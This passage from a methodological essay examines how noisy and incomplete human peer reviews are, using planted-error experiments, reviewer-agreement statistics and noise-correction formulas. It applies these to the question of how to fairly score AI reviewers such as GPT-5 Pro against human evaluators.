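Cortes and Lawrence looked at citations seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores were essentially unrelated to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. A correlation of 0.22 seems too weak to support the claim about poor papers, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality. Among accepted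 papers, the best predictor of citations was how confident the reviewers said they were (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because clear writing reassures reviewers and attracts readers.

Reviewing committees agree least on which papers deserve the highest honours. In 2021 the two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights, the conference's two levels of distinction, and had three in common. AI models couldn't separate ICLR's talks from its posters in the earlier study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez. If ICLR's choices are as unstable as those at NeurIPS, a second human committee might not have reproduced them either.

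### Errors planted in manuscripts

Studies of agreement can't show how many flaws all the reviewers overlook, because that requires knowing in advance what is wrong with the paper. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* using a paper with known flaws. They took a paper that another journal, the *BMJ*, had accepted, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

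Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the *BMJ*, reported in 2004 and 2008. About 600 reviewers received up to three papers in turn, each describing a clinical trial and containing nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They noticed biased randomisation, a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error, but many still missed it.

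These counts may slightly understate how many flaws reviewers can find, because someone who has found one fatal flaw and recommends rejection has little reason to list eight more. The experiments are also about twenty years old and cover one journal, so they provide little evidence of, for instance, how well mathematicians check proofs.

Still, the results imply that a pair of reviews is an incomplete list of a paper's problems. If each reviewer found a random 29% of the major errors, as on Schroter's first paper, two reviewers together would find about half of them and three would find 64%. Real reviewers would find fewer between them if they tend to notice the same conspicuous errors. If an AI reviewer found all nine errors and was scored against two reviews, it would get credit for four or five of them, and the rest would count as false alarms.

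The NeurIPS experiment offers some evidence about natural errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled papers with split decisions to read the other committee's reviews. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, but rejected four such papers because the organisers considered them fatally flawed.

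An older experiment is harder to interpret. Researchers resubmitted published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, according to *Publishing Without Journals (2026)*. Of the nine papers that were reviewed again, the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The original reviewers may have missed real flaws, or the second group may have been harsher because they had never heard of the authors. The same source cites a 2017 experiment at a computer-science conference, in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions.

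### Training, expertise and pay

Schroter's experiment was mainly a trial of reviewer training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others worked through a self-teaching package, and a control group received no training. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three of nine major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group, but still missed two thirds of them. Six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical evidence, that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

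Choosing better-qualified reviewers doesn't seem to increase agreement. In the Norwegian data, hand-picked specialists disagreed with one another about 15% more than other reviewers did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Specialists may notice more and so have more to disagree about, and the Norwegian specialists may also have received the most complicated applications. Reviewers whose role required them to examine an application in depth disagreed less, but only by about 6%. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, expertise made no difference to whether pairs of reviewers agreed on funding.

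The evidence on payment is mostly about speed. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor (2014) ran a field experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. A control group had six weeks to submit a report. A second group had four weeks, a third had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline, and a fourth was told that the journal would publish referees' turnaround times. The shorter deadline made referees considerably faster, and the money made them faster still. Publicity had a smaller effect, mainly on tenured professors. None of these changes had much effect on the quality of the reports.

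Two trials reported in 2025 suggest that paying reviewers speeds up peer review. *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250. Of these, 53% agreed to review, compared with 48% of those not offered money, and they finished about a day sooner with no measurable difference in quality. *Biology Open* paid £220 a review and cut the wait for a first decision from weeks to days. Its editors were satisfied with the reviews, but the trial had no randomised control group, so it is hard to say how much of the time saved was due to payment.

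None of these payment trials planted errors in papers, so a modest effect on accuracy could have gone unnoticed. They mostly rewarded people for agreeing to review or for being on time, and a payment that depended on the quality of the report might work differently. The Unjournal is a partial comparison. It vets and pays its evaluators, and they still sometimes differ widely on the same paper.

### Whether disagreement is error

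Two evaluators can disagree without either making a mistake, because they may apply different standards, as in the earlier example of the tutoring paper. An editor may also have chosen them because one knows the statistics and the other knows the subject, in which case we should expect their criticisms to overlap little. So the evidence of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that most reviews are mostly noise. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement could even be a bad sign, because reviewers who are too alike won't catch what the others miss.

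*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers a useful classification of the variation in people's judgments. Applied to peer review, level noise means some reviewers are harsher than others on everything. Pattern noise means a reviewer is harsher on certain kinds of work. Occasion noise means the same reviewer would judge the same work differently on another day.

Level noise, the variation in reviewers' general severity, appears to be small. Correcting for it would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5% in the Norwegian data, and it accounts for about 9% of the variance in Cortes and Lawrence's model. These figures fit poorly with the NIH researchers' explanation of their own results. They told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that individual reviewers were consistent but differed in how they turned a number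 of weaknesses into a score. If that were the main problem everywhere, correcting for severity should reduce disagreement much more than it does.

Most disagreement must then be pattern noise or occasion noise, and existing studies can't separate the two because their reviewers almost never assess the same paper twice. Having reviewers reassess a paper after a few months would be simple and informative. Any change of verdict would be an error by any standard, since the paper and the reviewer's expertise would be the same.

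Separate ratings for each criterion would also help, because reviewers who agree about a paper's rigour and novelty but weight them differently should give matching ratings on each criterion even when their overall scores differ. The evidence so far suggests that different weighting isn't the full explanation. The 412 scientists who reviewed NIH proposals disagreed on every criterion. At NeurIPS 2014, committees agreed less about a paper's likely impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about its overall score, although the impact question allowed only two answers, which lowers correlations.

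Researchers could also show reviewers each other's criticisms and ask whether they have changed their minds. The survey of chairs at NeurIPS 2021 is the closest thing to this. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Taken at face value, this suggests that clear mistakes were rare. But people are reluctant to admit mistakes, the survey covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and both sides replied for just 18.

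Reviewers may differ because editors chose them for different expertise. If so, criticisms that only one reviewer makes should mostly fall within that reviewer's speciality, and the other reviewers should usually accept them after reading them. Testing this would require a record of why each reviewer was chosen, which the reviews published by conferences don't include.

Different criteria could plausibly explain disagreement over ratings, so a gap of 20 points between two evaluators needn't mean that either is wrong. They are a much less plausible explanation for missing planted errors. A reviewer can reasonably consider a biased randomisation less important than a colleague does, but it is hard to think of sensible criteria that would justify not mentioning six or seven of nine major errors.

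### AI-written text in human reviews

More recently, language models have written some "human" reviews in part or in full. A 2024 study of reviews from four conferences in 2023 and 2024 estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. Huang, who describes the method, puts the figure for ICLR 2024 at 10.6%. The range is a share of sentences across a whole collection of reviews, though some later papers treat it as a share of reviews. The method can't identify which reviews are affected.

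The 21% figure given earlier appears to come from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. In November 2025 it screened about 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and classified that share as fully AI-generated. The company has an interest in the result, and detectors can misjudge text that a person wrote and an AI then polished. Even half that share would matter for the studies that used ICLR 2026 reviews as their human standard, including those by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez and by Fichtl and colleagues. Such a study would partly compare AI with AI. It might also overestimate how much two human reviewers agree, if both consulted the same chatbot. Researchers can avoid the problem by using reviews from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but those reviews may be in the training data of newer models.

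## The view that reviews are a noisy signal to be corrected statistically

Independent reviewers of the same paper agree only weakly, so an AI reviewer can't be expected to agree closely with any one of them. When statisticians have to use an unreliable instrument, they usually keep the measurements and estimate how much of each one is noise. In peer review, this means using the disagreement among human reviewers to estimate how well even an excellent AI reviewer could score.

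### A rating as average opinion plus noise

Imagine that every qualified evaluator in a field rated the same paper. The average of all those ratings is the pool's opinion of the paper, and a single evaluator's rating is

rating = μ + ε

where μ is the pool's opinion, the average rating that all qualified evaluators in the field would give the paper, and ε is one evaluator's departure from it. The model assumes that these departures average out to zero and that one evaluator's departure doesn't help predict another's. The correlation between two evaluators, r, is then the share of the variation in ratings that comes from μ:

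r = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + Var(ε))

Suppose an AI reviewer's ratings equaled μ exactly. They would correlate with one evaluator's ratings at √r, which is higher than the correlation r between two evaluators because only one of the two sets of ratings contains noise. For example, if μ has a standard deviation of 10 points across papers and individual noise also has a standard deviation of 10 points, two evaluators' ratings correlate at 0.5, and the AI's ratings correlate with each evaluator's at about 0.71.

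Many studies compare the AI with the average of several evaluators, which contains less noise than one rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and the AI that knows μ would correlate with the average at √r_k. An AI's correlation with an average is therefore not comparable with the correlation between two individuals. To convert it into a correlation with one evaluator, researchers multiply it by

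√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

This factor is √r divided by √r_k. With two evaluators per paper and r = 0.4, it is 0.84, so a correlation of 0.50 with the evaluators' average corresponds to 0.42 with either evaluator alone.

### Why human agreement isn't a ceiling

If two evaluators correlate at r, an AI reviewer that also correlates with evaluators at r predicts the pool's opinion as well as one more evaluator would. It can still improve until it reaches √r. Papers often describe agreement between humans as the most an AI could achieve. Klotzbücher and colleagues refer to a "human-human ceiling" and write that if evaluators agree with an alpha of only 0.5, it would be unrealistic to expect an AI to exceed that. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.264 between reviewers, and their best model exceeded it at 0.281. Under the noise model, a perfect predictor of the pool's opinion would reach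 about 0.51, so their model could still improve.

The mistake matters most once AI reviewers reach human levels of agreement. Anyone who takes r as the maximum will attribute a higher score to luck or leaked information. But the maximum is √r, and we would expect a system that had learned to discount individual evaluators' quirks to score above r.

### GPT-5 Pro and The Unjournal's evaluators

The Unjournal's ratings are suitable for this calculation because individual evaluators' scores are public. In April 2026 Klotzbücher and colleagues compared them with ratings from GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model. They gave the model each paper as a PDF, with instructions modelled on those for human evaluators. They told it to ignore authors' names, institutions and places of publication, and to write a critique of about 1,000 words before giving any numbers. The model rated each paper once.

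The comparison covers 45 papers, 37 of which had at least two human evaluators. Two evaluators' overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.432. GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.517 with the human average, which looks like a clear win for the model but is only partly due to the model's own merit. The papers had about 1.9 evaluators each, so the conversion factor is

√((1 + 0.9 × 0.432) / 1.9) ≈ 0.855

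and the model's correlation with a single evaluator is about 0.44. (Klotzbücher and colleagues, whose value for k is evidently less rounded, give 0.444.) By this measure, GPT-5 Pro predicted an evaluator's ratings about as well as a second evaluator did.

A perfect predictor of the pool's opinion would have reached a correlation of √0.432, or about 0.66. Dividing GPT-5 Pro's 0.444 by that value gives an estimated correlation with the pool's opinion of about 0.68, compared with 0.66 for a human evaluator. The model was therefore roughly level with one evaluator and well short of a perfect predictor.

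If that estimate is right, GPT-5 Pro could be useful as a third rater. Averaging two evaluators gives a reliability of 0.60, and averaging three would give 0.70. But this gain depends on the AI's errors being unrelated to those of the humans. Adding more runs of the same model as fourth and fifth raters wouldn't keep producing such gains, because averaging the runs reduces the model's random variation but not the systematic errors they share.

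### How well the result holds up

Klotzbücher and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-5 Pro "matches or exceeds" the agreement between evaluators, but in their abstract that it "approaches" that agreement on several criteria. The abstract's wording is safer because, with so few papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.66 for the human-human correlation and from 0.26 to 0.70 for the model's correlation with the human average. A perfect predictor's score, which is the square root of the human-human correlation, is similarly uncertain, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.81. Narrowing the human-human interval to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 250 papers with two evaluators each, more than four times as many as The Unjournal had evaluated by then.

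The order also reverses under Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks. It was 0.565 between evaluators but only 0.342 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average, or about 0.3 when the model's figure is converted to a single evaluator. This weakens the headline claim, because the formulas above are exact for Pearson's correlation and only approximate for rank correlation.

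The reversal probably occurs because papers with extreme ratings have much more influence on Pearson's correlation. GPT-5 Pro diverged from the evaluators most at the extremes. If two evaluators both rated a few papers very low and the model put those papers near the middle, the human pair's Pearson correlation would rise a lot and the model's would fall a lot. A funder who mainly wants to avoid bad papers should probably give the Pearson figures more weight. But a handful of unusual papers could also explain the whole reversal, and with 45 papers nobody can rule that out.

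There is a smaller discrepancy in the human baseline, the rank correlation between evaluators, which is 0.432 in one of the paper's tables and 0.38 in a figure. The table uses 37 papers, whereas the figure uses 45 pairs of evaluators, so a paper with three evaluators counts three times. GPT-5 Pro, at about 0.44, looks slightly better against the figure's baseline. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the 0.05 gap between them is several times larger than the model's lead of 0.012 in the table.

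The model's average error against the mean of two evaluators' ratings was 10.3 points, compared with an average difference of 11.0 between the two evaluators. This comparison gives the model an advantage because the mean of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating. The model's ratings were 6.4 points higher than the evaluators' on average.

Klotzbücher and colleagues also can't rule out that GPT-5 Pro's training data included some of the papers or discussions of them. OpenAI and other developers have since released newer models, and the study's appendix already includes GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The results are therefore better evidence of how to make the comparison than of how good AI reviewers are now.

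### Agreement on separate criteria

Evaluators agree much less about some qualities of a paper than about others. The table below lists the correlations that Klotzbücher and colleagues report and adds two columns calculated with the formulas above. "Model and one evaluator" is the converted correlation, and "Perfect predictor" is √r.

| Criterion | Two evaluators | Model and human average | Model and one evaluator | Perfect predictor |
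|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.432 | 0.517 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Methods | 0.362 | 0.536 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Contribution to knowledge | 0.179 | 0.459 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Logic and communication | 0.225 | 0.276 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Openness and replicability | −0.033 | 0.125 | – | – |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.130 | 0.429 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

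GPT-5 Pro's apparently near-perfect performance on contribution to knowledge and global relevance is probably an accident of the small sample. If all 37 papers count for each criterion, the confidence intervals for both human-human correlations include zero. If evaluators generally agree more than they did on these 37 papers, the perfect predictor's score should be higher and the model's performance less remarkable. The results for methods and for claims and evidence are more informative. The model did relatively well on methods and fell short of a second evaluator on claims and evidence, though an interval as wide as the others would cover both differences.

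The formulas can't be applied to openness, because they would require the square root of a negative number. Klotzbücher and colleagues treat low agreement between evaluators as real disagreement among experts and don't count the model's low score on such a criterion as a failure. No AI could do well against ratings like these, but the ratings also provide no evidence that the model judged openness correctly. Evaluators might disagree because they interpret the criterion differently, or because some check whether the data are online while others rely on the text.

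On average, GPT-5 Pro rated openness 17 points lower than the evaluators did, while it rated every other criterion at least 4 points higher. Noise in individual ratings would mostly cancel out over 45 papers, so the gap suggests that the model and the evaluators apply different standards. The model may have rated openness lower because it was given only the PDF and couldn't look for the authors' data and code elsewhere.

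### Why a good AI reviewer should avoid extreme ratings

According to Klotzbücher and colleagues, the model's most consistent failing is that it pulls very high and very low ratings towards the middle. They suspect that the training meant to make it safe and helpful discourages extreme answers. Noise in the human ratings could also explain at least part of this. Papers get very low human ratings partly because they are bad and partly because they happened to get harsh evaluators, so a fresh pair of evaluators would, on average, rate them closer to the middle.

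The size of this effect depends on the reliability of the average rating, which is about 0.59 with The Unjournal's 1.9 evaluators per paper. If the evaluators rate a paper 20 points below average, the best estimate of the pool's opinion is about 12 points below average. An AI that knew the pool's opinion exactly would therefore seem about 8 points too generous on such papers, and about 8 points too harsh on papers rated 20 points above average. Evidence that GPT-5 Pro compresses its ratings too much would have to show more compression than this.

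A much larger study suggests that noise in human reviews doesn't explain all of the disagreement between models and reviewers. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, collected 77,845 reviews of 28,033 papers and compared the ratings with those of nine open-weight models. They treated the human ratings as ground truth and did not correct for noise. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.15 at best and were 3 to 5 points too high on a 10-point scale.

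With an average of 2.8 reviews per paper and a single-review reliability of about 0.3, which is typical of the studies described earlier, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.74. Correcting for noise therefore raises the models' correlation from 0.15 to about 0.2, which is still poor. Noise in individual evaluators' ratings also can't explain the high ratings, because that noise averages out over thousands of papers.

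Akella and colleagues also found that the models' errors were far larger on papers that humans had rated from 0 to 3 (4.5 to 6.2 points) than on papers rated from 7 to 10 (0.55 to 1.02 points). They attribute this to the models' tendency to avoid low ratings. Some of the error on low-rated papers must come from selecting them by a noisy rating. On the same assumptions, a perfect predictor would miss by a little under 2 points on a paper that reviewers had rated 4 points below average. That leaves most of the error unexplained, so they are probably right that these models overrate weak papers.

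### Scoring a written review against a noisy one

Written criticisms have no mean or standard deviation, so the formulas for ratings don't apply to them. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) introduces a measure for text, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), that likewise doesn't need the human review to be correct. Mutual information is how much one learns about one thing by observing another. GEM estimates how much an AI's review reveals about what a human reviewer wrote about the same paper.

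The calculation uses the basic operation of a language model, which is to assign a probability to each possible next word. A model goes through the human review, y, and records how probable each successive word was. It then does this again with the AI's review, x, in view. If the AI's review makes the human's words easier to predict, it contains information about them. The score is

GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

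where P(y) is the probability of the whole human review and P(y | x) is its probability given the AI's review. Averaging over many papers gives an estimate of the mutual information between the two sets of reviews.

Applied directly, the formula would also reward a similar writing style or a mention of the paper's topic. To prevent this, another model first rewrites both reviews in a uniform, summarised form. A variant called GEM-S also supplies the paper's abstract in both steps, so a review gets no credit for what anyone could learn from the abstract.

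Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough papers, deleting or scrambling parts of reviews without consulting the papers again can't raise the reviews' score by more than a margin that depends on how accurate the language model's probabilities are. This is true even if the human reviews are noisy. Similarly, noise in ratings multiplies every AI's correlation by √r and leaves the AIs' ranking unchanged.

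The guarantee doesn't cover the comparison that most people care about, between two AI reviewers that notice different things, because neither review is a degraded copy of the other. The proof also assumes that, for a given paper, the AI's review and the human's are independent. That assumption fails if the human used a chatbot. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result requires a strong assumption and that GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o.

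They therefore tested the measure in practice. In one test, an instructor had graded about 180 reviews that students wrote of each other's machine-learning project proposals. GEM-S scores had a rank correlation of 0.479 with the grades, and GEM scores had one of 0.431. Asking GPT-4o to judge the reviews did slightly better, at 0.537. BLEU, an older measure based on shared words, had almost no correlation with the grades, at 0.023.

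The second test used 300 papers from ICLR 2023. Xu and colleagues took a human review of each paper, altered or replaced it, and measured the change in its score against two other human reviews. The table gives these changes in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
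| Replaced by a review based on the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o gave higher scores to reviews by an AI that had seen only the abstract than to reviews by people assigned the whole paper. It also gave higher scores to padded reviews. GEM and GEM-S did neither, which is a good reason to prefer them to an LLM judge when someone might try to inflate the score. But GPT-4o was much more sensitive than they were to the deletion of half a review.

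Xu and colleagues then ranked several AI models by their reviews of the same ICLR papers. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and several scored higher than human reviewers under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract. Human reviewers came first when the calculation also took into account a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI models repeat the limitations the authors admit to, while human reviewers often leave them out. If so, part of the overlap between AI and human reviews comes from the paper's own discussion section and is not evidence of critical ability. However, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, so they may have included the sort of points that AI reviewers tend to make, which would have put those reviewers at a disadvantage.

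*MMReview* accurately describes GEM as a measure of the overlap in meaning between AI and human reviews. GEM doesn't require the assumption that the human review is correct. But as with the hit rate, an AI still scores higher for repeating reviewers' common mistakes and gets no credit for sound points that they miss.

### A manuscript score tested against average ratings

A study from June 2026 shows how much researchers can achieve by averaging ratings without measuring their reliability. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested AIPR, a commercial service he founded that rates a manuscript from 0 to 100 on five dimensions and combines the ratings into an overall score. The sample was 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, of which the conference had rejected 150 and accepted 100 as posters and 50 as talks. He fixed and published the hypotheses before comparing any score with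 an outcome, which partly guards against bias from his financial interest in the result.

Georgantas allows for noisy reviews mainly by comparing AIPR with each paper's mean rating. The rank correlation was 0.52 when AIPR ran on the cheaper model GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.60 on a subset of 100 papers with the full GPT-5.4. He also splits the papers by how much their reviewers disagreed. With GPT-5.4-mini, the AUC for telling accepted from rejected papers was 0.86 where reviewers mostly agreed and 0.79 where they didn't, compared with 0.91 and 0.84 for GPT-5.4. Georgantas expected a modest drop, since the human decision is less reliable when reviewers disagree. Reviewers may also disagree more about borderline papers, which would be harder for AIPR to classify even if the decisions were perfectly reliable.

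Georgantas doesn't calculate how well the reviewers agree, because the data he released contain no individual ratings. But the data do include the mean, standard deviation and number of ratings for each paper, which are enough to estimate r. He also repeats the ceiling mistake by calling reviewer agreement an upper bound on any correlation between a score and the ratings.

The interpretation depends heavily on the missing correlation between two reviewers. If each paper had four reviews and two reviewers correlate at 0.3, another human reviewer would correlate with the four-review average at about 0.44, and AIPR's 0.52 to 0.60 would be better. If two reviewers correlate at 0.5, another reviewer would reach about 0.63, and AIPR would be slightly worse. Both values are plausible. Most estimates from other venues are near 0.3, but Georgantas deliberately included a large share of talks, and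 reviewers appear to agree more when a sample has more very good papers.

An AI reviewer's scores are also noisy, which lowers their correlation with human ratings just as noise in the ratings does. Georgantas compares AIPR with a one-paragraph prompt asking the same model for a score. AIPR had an AUC of 0.87 and the bare prompt had 0.80, a difference that might be due to chance. But when he repeated the ratings on ten papers, AIPR's scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, compared with 2.8 for the bare prompt. He concludes that AIPR's main contribution is reliability.

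That conclusion also requires knowing the spread of scores between papers. AIPR's scores on GPT-5.4 were bunched between about 58 and 83. A system that uses less of the scale will vary less between runs even if it is no better at telling papers apart. Georgantas regards the bunching as a strength because a stable number is easier to act on. Reporting an intraclass correlation, as studies of human reviewers do, would be more convincing.

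### Biases that the whole pool shares

Every correction described so far aims at the pool's average opinion. Averaging more evaluators removes more of the individual noise, but it leaves in place any bias that they all have. To include such a bias, the model needs another term:

rating = q + s + ε

where q is the paper's quality, s is the bias that the whole pool shares about that paper, and ε is individual noise as before. The pool's average opinion, μ, is q + s. As Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge about their own model, agreement between evaluators can't separate the two.

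Suppose that quality has a variance of 100, shared bias a variance of 50 and individual noise a variance of 150, and that all three are uncorrelated. Two evaluators' scores then correlate at 150/300, or 0.5. An AI that judged quality perfectly would correlate with one evaluator at 0.58. An AI that had learned the evaluators' shared opinion, bias included, would correlate at 0.71 and would appear to be the better reviewer. Averaging more evaluators widens the gap. With an unlimited number, the biased AI would correlate with the average at 1 and the perfect judge at 0.82.

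These variances are invented, and the real size of the shared bias is unknown. It is unlikely to be zero, given the evidence that reviewers favour famous authors. An AI trained on human reviews could easily learn the same preference. An experiment that changed only the authors' names could expose it, but collecting more reviews of the same papers wouldn't.

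## The view that only criticisms raised by several evaluators should count

Averaging ratings reduces their noise, but it doesn't show which written criticisms are mistaken. One way to find out is to check whether another evaluator made the same criticism. Two evaluators working separately probably won't misread a table in the same way, but both may well notice a serious flaw. A criticism that appears in both reports therefore seems more likely to be sound.

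The Unjournal uses this reasoning in its plans for testing AI reviewers. It acknowledges that its evaluations aren't ground truth and proposes to address this "somewhat" by focusing on criticisms that several evaluators raised, particularly where the paper's authors and The Unjournal's own managers agreed with them. Authors formally responded to only 16 of the 57 evaluations that Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked, so their agreement is often unavailable, and in practice the rule depends mainly on the evaluators and managers.

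### How managers make the lists

According to *Results*, an online supplement to the study by Klotzbücher and colleagues, the consensus critiques come from evaluation managers, who combine the evaluators' feedback in an internal database and label each criticism "Necessary", "Optional but important" or "Unsure". Their lists contain the concerns they considered most important, and may leave out points that one or more evaluators raised.

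This procedure differs slightly from the rule, because a manager can list a criticism that seems important even if only one evaluator raised it. The manager's judgment may be good, since the manager has usually read both reports, but it isn't a second independent observation of the flaw. The lists would be easier to interpret if each entry recorded how many evaluators had raised the point before seeing anyone else's report.

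The lists are also few and untested. When The Unjournal wrote its grant proposal, one person had identified consensus critiques for 14 papers. The Unjournal hoped to cover at least 50 papers, or 80 with more funding, and to measure whether different people would draw up the same list from the same reports. Without that check, it is hard to know how much a list reflects its compiler rather than the evaluators.

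### When a second evaluator's agreement helps

An invented example shows the rule's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a paper has 20 real flaws, and an evaluator could also raise any of 40 unsound objections. Two evaluators read the paper independently. Each raises any given flaw with probability 0.3 and any given unsound objection with probability 0.05. On average, one evaluator's list contains 20 × 0.3 = 6 flaws and 40 × 0.05 = 2 unsound objections, so 75% of its criticisms are sound.

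Both evaluators raise a given flaw with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a given unsound objection with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The table shows the average number of each kind of criticism over many such papers.

| Criticisms | Flaws | Unsound objections | Share that is sound | Share of the 20 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's list | 6.0 | 2.0 | 75% | 30% |
| Raised by both evaluators | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% | 9% |
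| Raised by only one of the two | 8.4 | 3.8 | 69% | 42% |
| Raised by at least one | 10.2 | 3.9 | 72% | 51% |

The shared list is very accurate, but it includes only 9% of the flaws. Most of the criticisms that the rule excludes are also sound. A researcher who ignores every criticism raised by only one evaluator avoids 3.8 unsound objections but misses 8.4 real flaws.

Some of these numbers are realistic. Reviewers at the *BMJ* found 29% of the major errors planted in the first paper they received, which is close to the 0.3 assumed here. In the example, about 24% of one evaluator's criticisms also appear in the other's report, a little below the 29% that Liang and colleagues found for pairs of reviewers at *Nature* journals. The number of possible unsound objections and the rate at which evaluators raise them are guesses.

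More evaluators would help a great deal. If ten people evaluated the same paper and a criticism counted once three of them had raised it, the resulting list would include 62% of the paper's flaws, and 96% of the criticisms on it would be sound. But at The Unjournal's rates, ten evaluators would cost $3,500 to $4,500 in fees alone. With the usual two, a researcher has to choose between a short, accurate list and a longer one with more mistakes.

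### Mistakes that evaluators share

The example assumes that evaluators' mistakes are spread over 40 different objections, so two evaluators rarely make the same one. But some mistakes are easy to make. In the tutoring example, any evaluator who skipped the appendix would probably raise the same unsound objection about the children who left.

Now suppose there are 4 common misreadings instead of the 40 scattered objections, and each evaluator makes each misreading with probability 0.5. One evaluator's list still has an average of 6 flaws and 2 unsound objections, so it is 75% sound. The shared list now has an average of 1.8 flaws and 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 misreading, so requiring agreement makes the list worse, at only 64% sound.

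The difference between the two cases is easier to see using odds. One evaluator's list has 6 flaws to 2 unsound objections, so the odds that a criticism on it is sound are 3 to 1. If a second evaluator independently makes the same criticism, the odds become

odds for a shared criticism = 3 × (probability of raising a flaw / probability of raising an unsound objection)

If evaluators' mistakes are scattered, the odds that the criticism is right are 3 × 0.3/0.05 = 18, a probability of 95%. If they often misread the paper in the same way, the odds are 3 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.8, a probability of 64%. A second evaluator's agreement supports a criticism only if evaluators are more likely to notice the same flaw than to make the same mistake.

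People often express this by saying that agreement is useful only when errors are independent. The two evaluators in the second case never spoke to each other, but their errors weren't independent, because the same features of the paper misled both of them. Shared training can have a similar effect. If a field's evaluators have all learned to distrust a method that is appropriate for the question, they will agree that the method is a flaw.

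Researchers can't tell from the amount of overlap which case they are in. In the example, common misreadings raise the overlap between the evaluators' lists from 24% to 35%. Anyone who saw only the reports would probably take the higher figure as a sign of better reviewing.

### Scoring a perfect AI reviewer

Now suppose an AI reviewer finds all 20 flaws in the paper and makes no unsound objections. It covers 1.8/1.9, or 95%, of the shared list from the first case, where mistakes are scattered. Its precision is 1.8/20, or 9%, because only 1.8 of its 20 criticisms appear on that list. The other 18.2 are correct but count as false alarms.

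The scores of two other reviewers are useful comparisons for this one. One reviewer is a third human evaluator who behaves like the first two. The other is an AI that raises all 60 possible criticisms without trying to separate the good ones from the bad.

| Reviewer | Coverage of the shared list | Precision against the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI reviewer | 95% | 9% |
| Third human evaluator | 29% | 7% |
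| AI that raises every possible criticism | 100% | 3% |

Precision barely distinguishes a perfect reviewer from an ordinary one, so here it is nearly useless for measuring whether an AI's criticisms are sound. Coverage distinguishes them much better, but longer lists score higher, and the indiscriminate AI outscores the perfect one. Researchers therefore need to limit the number of criticisms, as Liang and colleagues did when they cut the lists to equal length before comparing them.

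Consensus critiques can thus show what an AI reviewer missed, but they can't show that its other points are wrong. *Results* includes the caveat that a low precision score doesn't necessarily mean the AI raised irrelevant concerns. But it labels the precision axis of its main chart as the share of AI issues "that are substantive", which would mislead a reader who looked only at the chart.

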